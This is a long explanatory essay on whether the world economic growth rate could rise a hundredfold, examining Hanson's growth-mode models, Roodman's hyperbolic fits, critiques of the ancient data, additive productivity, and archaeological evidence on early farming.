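# Hundredfold jumps in the economic growth rate: what could cause one, and why forecasters doubt it

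## What a hundredfold rise in the growth rate means

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) puts world economic growth since 1900 at about 3% a year, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Before about 1700, growth was far slower, and output took centuries to double. Since the growth rate has risen before, it might rise again. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued that the next rise could be about a hundredfold, which would make the world economy double in weeks or months. Most recent writing on fast growth is about a smaller rise, five- to tenfold, caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Readers can easily take an argument for the smaller rise as support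 for the larger one, so this section starts with the arithmetic.

### Rates, doubling times and levels

Economic growth here means growth in gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Davidson, who wrote the report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, equivalently defines it as population multiplied by average income. Output can therefore double because population doubles, because average income doubles, or because both rise by smaller amounts. For most of history, nearly all the growth came from population.

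Economists state growth rates in two ways. The simple annual rate is the percentage increase in output from one year to the next. The continuous rate treats growth as compounding at every instant. If output starts at Y and grows at a continuous rate g, then after t years it is Y × e^(gt), and it doubles every 0.69/g years. At today's pace, the two rates are nearly equal. Simple growth of 3% is a continuous rate of 2.96%, and output doubles in about 23 years.

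If the continuous rate rises a hundredfold, the doubling time falls from 23 years to about 12 weeks, and output grows about 19-fold in a year. That is as much as output would grow in a century at the present rate of 3% a year.

Multiplying the simple rate by a hundred gives a different answer. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones mentions "a 300% growth rate" as something a careless reading of history might justify. If that is simple annual growth, output ends the year at four times its starting level. It doubles every six months, which is only about 47 times the present continuous rate. If 300% is a continuous rate, output rises 20-fold in a year. A forecast that doesn't specify the kind of rate is therefore hard to score.

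The result also depends on the starting growth rate. Hanson begins with a world economy that doubles every 15 years, or grows about 4.7% a year. At a hundred times that pace, the economy would double in about 8 weeks and grow 100-fold in a year.

A hundredfold rise in the growth rate is different from a hundredfold rise in the *level* of output. At a steady 3% growth rate, the world will produce a hundred times as much as today in about 156 years. A new technology can also raise output once without permanently raising growth, which economists call a level effect. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. Better lighting made work safer and easier to see, and productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it. Once they all had it, output per hour stayed higher but its growth fell back to the old trend. The electric dynamo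 raised growth for longer because it led to a series of further inventions and factory redesigns, each of which boosted growth temporarily, and these boosts overlapped. An invention such as the microscope can keep growth higher for even longer by making research more efficient.

News reports often blur the difference between a higher growth rate and a one-off gain in output. In The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* (2026), Musk expects AI to add "20-30 percent to global economic growth", which the report equates with $20 trillion to $30 trillion of production. Those sums are roughly a sixth to a quarter of what the world now produces in a year, so the statement makes most sense as a one-off gain in the level of output. Spread over ten years, such a gain would add about 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, which would then return to its previous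 rate.

A small but lasting rise in the growth rate of output can eventually add more than a large one-time increase in its level. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a 2023 projection by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that includes both an 18% gain in productivity over ten years and an extra percentage point of growth every year. The productivity gain multiplies output by 1.18 and goes no higher, while the extra growth multiplies it by 1.22 after 20 years and by 1.64 after 50.

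### Hanson's observation

Hanson bases his claim on very long-run history. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, he noted that the number of human hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and industrial output came to double about every 15 years, some 60 times as fast again. If a third transition resembled those two, growth would speed up by another factor of 60 to 250. Hanson had first worked the idea out as a statistical model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which forecasts such a jump only if a faster mode of growth is possible and resembles the earlier ones. The printed magazine article sounds firmer, opening with Hanson expecting an upheaval greater than the agricultural and industrial revolutions.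 He complained on his blog that the last draft had said only that an equally dramatic one "may" follow.

The article puts the new doubling time at between a week and a month, but its other numbers give about three weeks to three months (15 years divided by 250 and by 60). The shorter times probably come from the 1998 model, in which the industrial economy is still speeding up and will eventually double every 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by the same factors gives nine days to five and a half weeks. So even within Hanson's own work, "a hundredfold jump" covers doubling times from about a week to three months, depending on which past transition the next one resembles and what counts as the present growth rate.

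### A ladder of claims

People who predict "much faster growth" have very different rates in mind, between today's and Hanson's. The table converts each claim to the same terms, starting from 3% a year.

| Annual growth of world output | Output after one year | Doubling time | Multiple of today's continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (today) | 1.03 times | 23 years | 1 |
| 4 to 5% | 1.04 to 1.05 times | 14 to 18 years | 1.3 to 1.7 |
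| 10 to 15% | 1.10 to 1.15 times | 5 to 7 years | 3 to 5 |
| 30% ("explosive growth") | 1.3 times | 2.6 years | 9 |
| 100% (a yearly doubling) | 2 times | 1 year | 23 |
| About 1,800% (a hundredfold jump) | 19 times | 12 weeks | 100 |

Most economists who have published a number expect AI to raise growth by at most a few percentage points a year. Cunningham lists fourteen forecasts of AI's effect, published between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds 2.8 points a year or less, and the lowest, by Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff, forecasters and others, the median answer in each group was US growth of 2.5%. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas take an extra 0.3 points a year as a reasonable scenario and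 see little evidence for a singularity. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found a larger but still modest effect in a simulation. Growth was faster by an average of 3.8 points a year, with a median of 2.6, when AI could replace people completely than when it could only assist them.

Some economies have grown by 10 to 15% a year, but the world as a whole never has. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu agree that several East Asian economies reached double-digit growth while catching up with richer countries. Those economies could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere, which the whole world cannot do.

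Modellers argue most fiercely over growth of about 30% a year, and their published disagreement stops at about that level, roughly a tenfold rise. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe a dispute that ranges from a gain of under 2% in output over ten years to growth above 30% every year. The highest projection on Cunningham's list, about 30% by 2035, comes from a model by their own institute, Epoch AI. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally expect such growth so soon. The next highest projection, by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, reaches 18%. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) still gives a range of 0.1% to 30% of added growth a year.

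Even 30% annual growth is hard to picture. Davidson gives the example of electrification, which took Britain and the United States about 70 years and would take seven at ten times the speed. Jones points out that income per head in the United States is now about 100 times the starvation threshold, and that 25 years of 30% growth would multiply it by roughly another 1,000 (exact compounding gives about 700). Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, says that with 20% growth, children would grow up to be about 500 times richer than their parents. After a hundredfold jump in the growth rate, output would rise 500-fold in a little over two years, and electrification would take eight or nine months.

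Above 30%, there are few modelled forecasts and more loose claims. In December 2025 Musk wrote that "triple-digit" growth was possible in about five years, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. At triple-digit rates, output would at least double each year but grow slightly less than 11-fold. Even that is slower than growth after a hundredfold jump, which would be a four-digit figure as a simple annual percentage. Few forecasters besides Hanson consider growth that fast.

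### Size, suddenness and duration

A jump of a given size can arrive gradually or abruptly. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed a test of abruptness that has become standard, which is whether world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. If it does, people get some years of strange but slower growth as a warning. The test works at any scale, by comparing a doubling in 4n years with one in n years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies it to estimates of world output since prehistory and finds two likely cases where the slower doubling did not come first, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The data for those millennia are sparse. The Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate 60-fold by Hanson's figures, but it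 passes the test because a slower doubling came first at every stage.

A gradual change can still feel abrupt to those living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year, while human output stays constant. If AI starts at about 1% of human output, total output grows by about 2%, then 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in successive years. With a little ordinary human growth added, this economy passes Christiano's test, because it doubles over the four years before the year in which it doubles. But anyone watching the statistics would have seen nothing unusual until about three years before that one-year doubling. Hanson's timetable is similar. If the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, relative to the growth rates involved, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear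 departure from trend, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

Definitions of explosive growth omit duration more often than any other element. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, counts a year as explosive only if world output exceeds 130% of its highest previous level, so that a rebound from a catastrophe does not qualify. A single such year would be enough. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu instead requires growth of at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade.

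A hundredfold jump might not last the ten years that Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires. Ten years at such a rate would equal a thousand years of present growth and multiply output about seven trillion times. Hanson's history suggests a much shorter era. By his count, the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era, and ten times so far in the industrial era. At 12 weeks each, seven to ten doublings take about two years. A new era that followed the old pattern could therefore raise output somewhere between 100-fold and 1,000-fold and end within two and a half years.

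### A pattern or a mechanism

Forecasters can support a prediction like this with a historical pattern, arguing that growth has leapt by some factor before and so may do so again. They can also describe a mechanism that would speed up growth, in enough detail to say by how much and under which conditions. Davidson's case for a tenfold rise uses both. He argues that growth has become perhaps 100 times faster over human history, and that people who cannot explain why should be slow to rule out another factor of ten. He then turns to theories of growth, in which AI that can replace workers and researchers feeds back into the production of more AI.

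Jones objects to the pattern because the ratio depends on how slow early growth was. If growth in the distant past was 0.3% a year, it has since risen tenfold. If it was 0.03%, the rise is a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones thinks history securely shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Another rise of that size would take today's growth rate from 3% to 6%.

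Davidson answers with an imaginary economist in 1600 who has seen growth go from 0.03% to 0.3% and wrongly rules out 3% because growth has never risen by more than 0.3 points. Davidson also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, which excludes the zeros and the infinite ratio. The pattern is still a reason not to dismiss a large rise out of hand, which is all Davidson claims. It is much less useful for choosing between ten and a hundred, because that choice depends on ancient growth rates that nobody knows well.

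Hanson, too, offers a mechanism alongside the pattern. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so machines able to do most human mental work would relieve the economy's main shortage, which is labor. Factories could make these workers far faster than families can raise and educate them, the cost of computing would keep falling, and heavier use of computers would speed up their improvement. Hanson gives a number only for the first effect, writing that making workers to order "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". The factor of 60 to 250 comes entirely from the pattern.

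## Statistical models of output over two million years

Hanson's factor of 60 to 250 comes from a curve fitted to estimates of past world output. Other researchers have fitted much the same estimates with a curve on which growth speeds up continuously instead of in jumps. A hundredfold jump looks like a natural extrapolation of the first curve but not of the second, and the data are too poor to choose between them with any confidence.

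### A history of output in 54 numbers

Direct estimates of world output go back only a century or two. For earlier times, Hanson used a series that the economist Brad De Long had built from population estimates reaching back to one million BC. De Long could do this because income per head stayed near subsistence for most of history, so population is a fair guide to total output. Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onwards. He replaced the older ones, which he called "forty year old speculations", with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 data points, and two of them cover more than 99% of the period.

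Hanson first modelled output as a sum of exponentials. Each term is a growth mode, a part of the economy that grows at its own constant rate. A slow mode that starts larger makes up nearly all of output at first, until a faster one overtakes it and largely determines the overall growth rate. With four terms, the best fit has an average error of 1.8%, and the modes double every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three terms fit visibly worse. The 58-year mode matches no recognised era. Hanson thought it appeared only because a plain sum cannot make the transition from farming to industry as gradual as the data require.

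His second model handles this with a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a controls how abrupt the transition is. Differentiating the formula shows that the growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, where the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). When a is 1, the formula is the plain sum again. When a is very large, the weight goes from almost 0 to almost 1 as soon as y overtakes x, so growth jumps. When a is close to zero, the weight rises slowly, and the new mode lifts growth well before it is the larger of the two. If the new mode is much faster than the old, its weight takes about 6.3/a of the new doubling times to climb from 10% to 90%.

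The three-mode version of this model has as many adjustable numbers as the four-term sum and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%. Hanson prefers it. The speed-ups in the table follow from his doubling times.

| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the previous mode | Speed-up over the previous mode | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | about 150 (compared with animal brain size) | not estimated |
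| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 | 0.094 |

By these figures, farming took over in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three of its own doublings. Industry is taking more than 400 years, or nearly 70 of its doublings. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for the same land and labor, while better farming released workers for industry and industry in turn improved farming. That is plausible, but the labels "farming" and "industry" are hard to take literally if industry overtook the older mode only in 2020. Much of the factory and office economy of the late twentieth century would then count as part of the "old" mode, as Hanson acknowledges.

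He also suggests that a faster mode may not be able to start until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. For the industrial mode, he looked for something that was already growing at the new pace while the world economy was still growing slowly, and found scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. He describes this as weak evidence. It offers a possible cause for one transition after the fact, but no estimate of how large the next one should be.

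### From the fit to a doubling time of weeks

Hanson forecasts by assuming that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups in the CES model gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The other model, a sum of exponentials, gives a much less precise forecast. Treated in the same way, it yields possible doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), which first announced the work, gave a similar range, from one month to four years. The two models fit the past almost equally well, but their forecasts differ because the sum splits the rise of industry into a fifteenfold speed-up and a fourfold one, and the next speed-up might resemble either. The forecast of a hundredfold jump therefore requires treating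 the rise of industry as a single transition.

The estimate of about two weeks also relies on a comparison from outside economics. One of the three speed-ups behind it compares the growth of the human hunter population with that of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson included brain growth as the process that came before human population growth, though he acknowledged that it doesn't translate directly into output. The other two speed-ups are economic, but one of them uses a doubling time that the world economy has not reached.

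Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century, when output grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. The CES model, which produced the two-week forecast, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put industry's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, so it was arguably better at predicting speeds than dates. The test did not require either model to predict a growth mode that was not yet visible in the data, as forecasting a new jump does.

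The CES model's dates for the next transition are unreliable. If the industrial mode lasted for as much growth as hunting or farming did, the model would put the transition in 1976 or 1996, both already past when Hanson wrote. Measuring the length of an era differently moves the dates to 2067 and 2075. As an illustration, he described a transition that first becomes noticeable in 2041, with growth 6% faster than before (for example, 6.4% a year instead of 6%). If nothing slowed the transition, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

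These figures come from a May 2000 revision, which Hanson replaced that October. The October version keeps both models and the round factor of a hundred between modes, but states the conclusion more carefully. Hanson wrote in May that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, and in October that it "could". The October abstract uses the phrase "weakly suggests" for a doubling time measured in days. The estimate hardly changed, going from "perhaps as short as two weeks" to "roughly two weeks or less".

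### Growth that speeds up with size

The main rival to a sequence of modes is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as output rises:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with output. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. For any B above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

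In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which they called doomsday. They reasoned that a population's size should affect its growth rate, because people copy each other's inventions and compete for resources. In exponential growth, a population split into two separate halves would grow just as fast as before.

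In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer extended the idea back a million years and proposed a cause: a larger population has more ideas, and the resulting better techniques feed a still larger population. He compared the growth rate in each interval with the population at its start, rather than fitting population against dates, and estimated B at between 1.0 and 1.2. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses De Long's figures for output, likewise describes growth rates as rising roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy.

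The most careful statistical work in this family is by David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objected that earlier authors had drawn a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as a separate error. In a process that feeds on itself, an error has consequences: an epidemic that delays an invention also delays everything built on that invention. Roodman's model applies random shocks continuously and lets them feed into later growth, so it produces a range of possible histories instead of one line. (A copy of the paper went online in May 2026, but the work dates from June 2020 and its data end in 2019.)

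Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using output since 10,000 BC. In repeated simulations of the fitted model from 10,000 BC, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In simulations starting from output in 2019, the median path reaches infinity in 2047, and the probability of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He treats the result as an outside view, a forecast from the broad record that ignores present details. He also takes it as a reason to doubt that the next century must be as steady as the last two.

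The estimate of B stays similar under several changes to the data. Scaling the ancient figures down or up within their margins of error moves it to 0.49 or 0.62, and the median explosion date to 2050 or 2043. But when Roodman starts the model a million years ago, it gives a 98% chance that output never takes off. When he applies it to average income instead of total output, the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BC. With data ending in 2000, the median explosion date was 2031, and adding 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later.

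### Two routes to a hundredfold rate

Hanson's and Roodman's models both lead to extremely fast growth within decades, but they differ greatly in how the economy would reach it.

In a hyperbolic model with B at 0.55, an economy growing at 3% a year today must multiply its output by 100^(1/0.55), or about 4,300, for its growth rate to rise a hundredfold. Because the growth rate g increases at the rate B × g², this takes about 60 years. Growth reaches around 30% a year after 55 years, when output is 66 times today's. Going from a tenfold rate to a hundredfold one takes only another five or six years, and output would become infinite about seven months later.

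In the mode model, the new growth rate depends on the new mode, not on the size of the economy. The next table applies Hanson's formula to a switch from doubling every 6.3 years to doubling every 2.3 weeks. The count starts when growth is 6% faster than before.

| Model | Rise in output before growth is 100 times as fast | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 4,300-fold | 60 years |
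| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 100-fold | 33 years |
| Modes, transition as sharp as farming's (a = 2.4) | 1.7-fold | 12 weeks |
| Modes, transition as gradual as industry's (a = 0.094) | about 600,000-fold | 6 years |

If the next transition were as sharp as the one to farming, the whole jump would happen within a single doubling of output. If it were as gradual as the one to industry, output would have to rise even more than in the hyperbolic case to complete the jump, but would do so within about six years. Hanson's illustration uses the gradual version. There is one past example of each, so we can't tell from history which to expect.

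An economy growing hyperbolically would spend decades at two, five and ten times the present growth rate before it came near a hundred, so evidence for hyperbolic growth is not evidence for a hundredfold *jump*. If growth stopped accelerating along the way, because something essential ran short or because people chose to consume more and invest less, it would never reach the hundredfold rate. In one of Roodman's simulations, explosive growth used up natural resources and output then collapsed.

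Sixty years from now is the late 2080s, but Roodman's median date for the explosion is 2047. His model gives an earlier date because it does not start from the actual growth rate. An explosion in 2047 implies growth of roughly 6.5% a year in 2019, about twice the real figure.

### Whether the early data can bear the weight

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who spent a long time on premodern growth, doubts that there was a hyperbolic trend to extrapolate. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. His question is whether it had already been speeding up for thousands of years, as Kremer's theory requires, or whether something changed in those few centuries. When he fitted the hyperbolic formula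 to population up to 1700 only, the plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, or plain exponential growth. He gives that result little weight either, because the numbers are so poor. (The next section takes up the archaeological evidence he gathered.)

In a comment on the post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing the wrong claim. The draft had defined the hypothesis as a growth rate "roughly proportional" to output, which means B = 1. But any B above zero sends output to infinity in finite time, and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. He also complained that neither Garfinkel nor most other people in the debate said what would count as a bad fit. If a model's error term is unrestricted, any curve fits any data. Garfinkel accepted both criticisms. Neither makes the early data more reliable, though, and Roodman conceded that the data might be too bad for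 elaborate mathematics to add much to an informal argument.

Roodman tested whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions could be random fluctuations around a smooth acceleration, and found that within his model they could not. When fitted to data up to 1700, the model gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He conceded that episodic growth was "quite plausible", and thought it quite possible that all the episodes are already over.

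Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who proposed the test of abruptness, defended continuous acceleration in the same discussion with a simple calculation. Suppose output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same pace, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and output only doubled by 1500, the same reasoning gives about 100-fold growth, which is much less absurd. The argument for acceleration before 1500 therefore depends on whether one ancient estimate is off by perhaps a factor of two, and Christiano agreed that such an error is likely. He still preferred the hyperbolic model, partly because it has fewer adjustable numbers and partly because three plain exponentials fit the more reliable data after 1500 poorly.

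Garfinkel's criticism of Kremer weakens Hanson's case at least as much, because Hanson's speed-ups are ratios of growth rates drawn from the same ancient figures. The hunting rate has the weakest support. Roodman points out that the estimate of 10,000 people two million years ago comes from genetics and refers to the breeding population from which people now alive descend, not to everyone living at the time. The figure of half a million for 750,000 BC seems to be an arithmetical error, since its source multiplies an area by a population density and the product is actually 9.65 million. Kenneth Weiss, the scientist responsible, readily assumed there was a mistake when Roodman asked. Although nobody seriously proposes 9.65 million as the right number, it is more than twice the roughly 4 million in Roodman's series for 10,000 BC. If it were right, the hunting population would have shrunk, and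 the speed-up to farming would be meaningless.

Roodman has another objection to modes, which better data would not resolve. Taken literally, Hanson's formula implies that industry already existed in a tiny form among our ancestors two million years ago, and grew exponentially until it became visible in the eighteenth century. The model makes growth depend on the date rather than on the state of the economy, so it does not explain the growth. Hanson's idea of a minimum size for each mode would answer this objection, but the equation he fitted does not include it.

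The argument that much faster growth is possible may not require choosing between steady acceleration and Hanson's modes. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky judges that the record fits steady acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously. If that turned out to be wrong, he would turn to Hanson's modes and still expect a good chance of explosive growth this century, though his argument would be somewhat weaker. I think that is fair for the broad claim, but it gives much less support to a specific factor of a hundred, because Karnofsky sees no strong reason why modes should follow any regular pattern and calls Hanson's extrapolation "merely a best guess".

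### The slowdown since about 1960

The most recent data are the best, and they fit neither curve well. Slate Star Codex's blog post "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled" plots the doubling time of the world economy through history. The doubling time falls along a nearly straight line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century, until the trend breaks. In Roodman's fit, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is progressively higher than the model's predictions, and from 1960 onwards it falls further and further behind them.

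Hanson's preferred model also misses the slowdown. It has industry overtaking the older mode in 2020 and a final doubling time of 6.3 years, which implies that the world economy should now be growing at about 5.7% a year and still speeding up. Part of the gap from the actual 3% comes from measurement, because De Long added an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods, which amounts to about 0.7 points a year. Even after allowing for this, the model is around two points too high. Hanson calculates the two-week figure from the 6.3-year doubling time, an extrapolation that growth over the past quarter of a century has not supported.

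Defenders of acceleration attribute the leveling off of growth to a break in Kremer's loop, in which ideas raise output, output raises population, and population raises the supply of ideas. In a report published as Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Davidson dates the break to about 1880, when people in richer countries began to respond to higher incomes by having fewer children. On this account, hyperbolic growth could resume if machines supplied ideas as extra people once did. Roodman adds, in a plain-language essay for Open Philanthropy, that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

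This argument is reasonable, but it no longer relies on the curve. It makes the trend conditional on a certain feedback, so a forecast depends on whether AI restores that feedback and how strongly. The sections on growth theory address this question.

### Productivity in equal steps

Recent work on productivity suggests that even the industrial era may not be exponential. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantity of labor and capital does not account for, and economists use it as a rough measure of technology. They usually assume that it grows by a constant percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compare that assumption with a simpler one, that productivity rises by the same absolute amount each year. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve, not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report.)

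If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That increase was 2.5% growth at the start but only 1% sixty years later, when productivity had reached 2.5. Equal yearly increases therefore produce the slowdown that seems puzzling under the usual assumption of a constant percentage growth rate.

For each year since 1890, the economists forecast American productivity ten years ahead with both the exponential and the additive model, using only earlier data to estimate the trend, and scored the forecasts. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% weight, but by the end of the sample nearly all the weight had moved to the additive model, whose average squared error was less than half as large. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% higher, with Ireland the notable exception. Productivity in Korea and Taiwan also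 followed a straight line for long stretches, even in their years of "miracle" growth. The evidence from China, where growth took off around 1980, is inconclusive. In a newer version of the paper, Jones and colleagues are a little more guarded, describing growth as "conditionally additive" and resting the case mainly on the United States.

Productivity steps of constant size cannot describe all of history, as The Roots of Progress, a blog about technology and progress, pointed out in response to earlier work by Thomas Philippon. Over the centuries, productivity has risen faster than a straight line. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) accounts for this by letting the size of the step change in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. The result resembles Hanson's picture, with new eras and sudden breaks, but the breaks are small. Around 1930, the annual step in American productivity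 rose to about three and a half times its earlier size. Within each era, the growth rate drifts down toward zero instead of holding steady.

This evidence concerns productivity, mostly in rich countries since 1890, and does not cover farming or machines that could replace workers. Output can still grow faster than productivity when people add capital or the workforce expands. But the evidence does show that the shape of a curve over one period reveals little about the next, since both models missed the break around 1930 and their forecasts for the 1950s were far too low.

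### What two or three transitions can settle

The long record shows that the growth rate has not always been what it is now. Even if the ancient population figures are unreliable, output could not have grown at 3% a year for even a thousand years. Roodman's data are also inconsistent with exponential growth at any constant rate.

Hanson's method roughly assumes that the size of each speed-up is a random draw from a single log-normal distribution. His two economic speed-ups are about 250-fold and 140-fold. A standard 90% prediction interval for the next one, based on those two numbers, runs from about tenfold to a few thousand-fold, which means a doubling time of anywhere from several months to less than a day. Replacing the fitted industrial doubling time of 6.3 years with the observed 15 years lowers the second ratio to 60 and widens the interval to between a seventeenfold *slowdown* and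 a 250,000-fold speed-up. Adding the growth of animal brains as a third transition to the original two narrows the interval to between 65-fold and 470-fold. The apparent precision of Hanson's forecast comes largely from that addition and from using a fitted doubling time that has not been observed.

All these intervals also depend on the assumptions that there will be another transition and that it will follow the same pattern as the earlier ones. More data of the same kind could not establish either assumption. Roodman notes that the pattern does not stop at a doubling time of two weeks. By the same reasoning, a further growth mode would follow within days and double the economy in seconds. Hanson avoids this conclusion by expecting growth to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. That is a sensible reason for the sequence to end, but it comes from physics rather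 than the curve, and such limits could also end the sequence before the next jump.

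## What archaeology and economic history show about farming and industry

Hanson estimates that economic growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, based on average growth rates over whole eras. Archaeologists and economic historians have measured growth over periods much closer to each transition. Industry brought a large speed-up, but it took about 250 years, and estimates of its size in Britain range from a few-fold to infinite. Hanson's figure for farming depends almost entirely on how one averages growth over two million years of hunting.

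In his article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson calculates the growth rate for the hunting era from only two population figures, 10,000 people at the start and 4 million just before farming began. That 400-fold rise over two million years works out to 0.0003% a year, compared with 0.077% for farming. The calculation assumes that the number of hunters rose fairly steadily.

### Counting people who left no records

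Archaeologists estimate prehistoric population growth mainly from radiocarbon dates. A plant or animal stops taking in carbon when it dies, and its radioactive carbon then decays at a known rate, so laboratories can date charcoal, seeds or bone from ancient camps. More people leave more of this material behind. If a region yields twice as many dates from one millennium as from the one before, its population probably doubled. Researchers have to correct for the gradual loss of older material. Each date also has a margin of error, so they spread it over its possible years and add the results into a single curve. The curve shows only relative population size, which is enough to calculate a growth rate.

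A population with many births also buries many children, so archaeologists can gauge fertility from the share of immature skeletons in cemeteries. They cannot reliably gauge growth this way, because it also depends on the death rate, which they cannot determine from the skeletons. Geneticists can estimate the size of past populations from the variety of genes in living people, but turning those estimates into a growth rate requires uncertain assumptions, and their studies have disagreed about whether farming affected growth.

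### Foragers and early farmers

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) presents the most direct challenge to a 250-fold speed-up. It uses 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where the population grew by 0.041% a year between about 11,000 and 4000 BC, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. People there lived by foraging throughout that period. Published rates for Australia, North America as a whole and Europe were about the same, although the Europeans were already farming or starting to farm. The North American rate also showed no lasting change when people there began to farm. On this evidence, early farming populations grew no faster in the long run than foraging populations of the same time.

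Other archaeologists do find an acceleration. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared skeletons from European cemeteries with radiocarbon dates. Both showed faster growth after farming arrived, and this rise in births and numbers among early farmers is called the Neolithic demographic transition. For Britain and Ireland, Bevan, Colledge and colleagues (2017), in *Holocene fluctuations in human population demonstrate repeated links to food production*, gathered more than 30,000 dates. The count rises by more than 1% a year between about 4000 and 3850 BC, just as cereal farming arrives, though they warn against reading that directly as population growth. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds that growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu shifted about a century after the earliest rice farming.

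These findings conflict mostly because they cover different lengths of time. According to the Kyushu study, its growth rates are high partly because it covers a short period, and they are not comparable with rates from other regions' transitions. Population booms among early farmers were often followed by declines. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that the population of the central Mediterranean began to rise around 6150 BC, peaked about six centuries later and then fell for a thousand years. An average over several millennia includes both the boom and the decline. Even among the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado, the population could grow or shrink over a single century at more than ten times the long-run rate.

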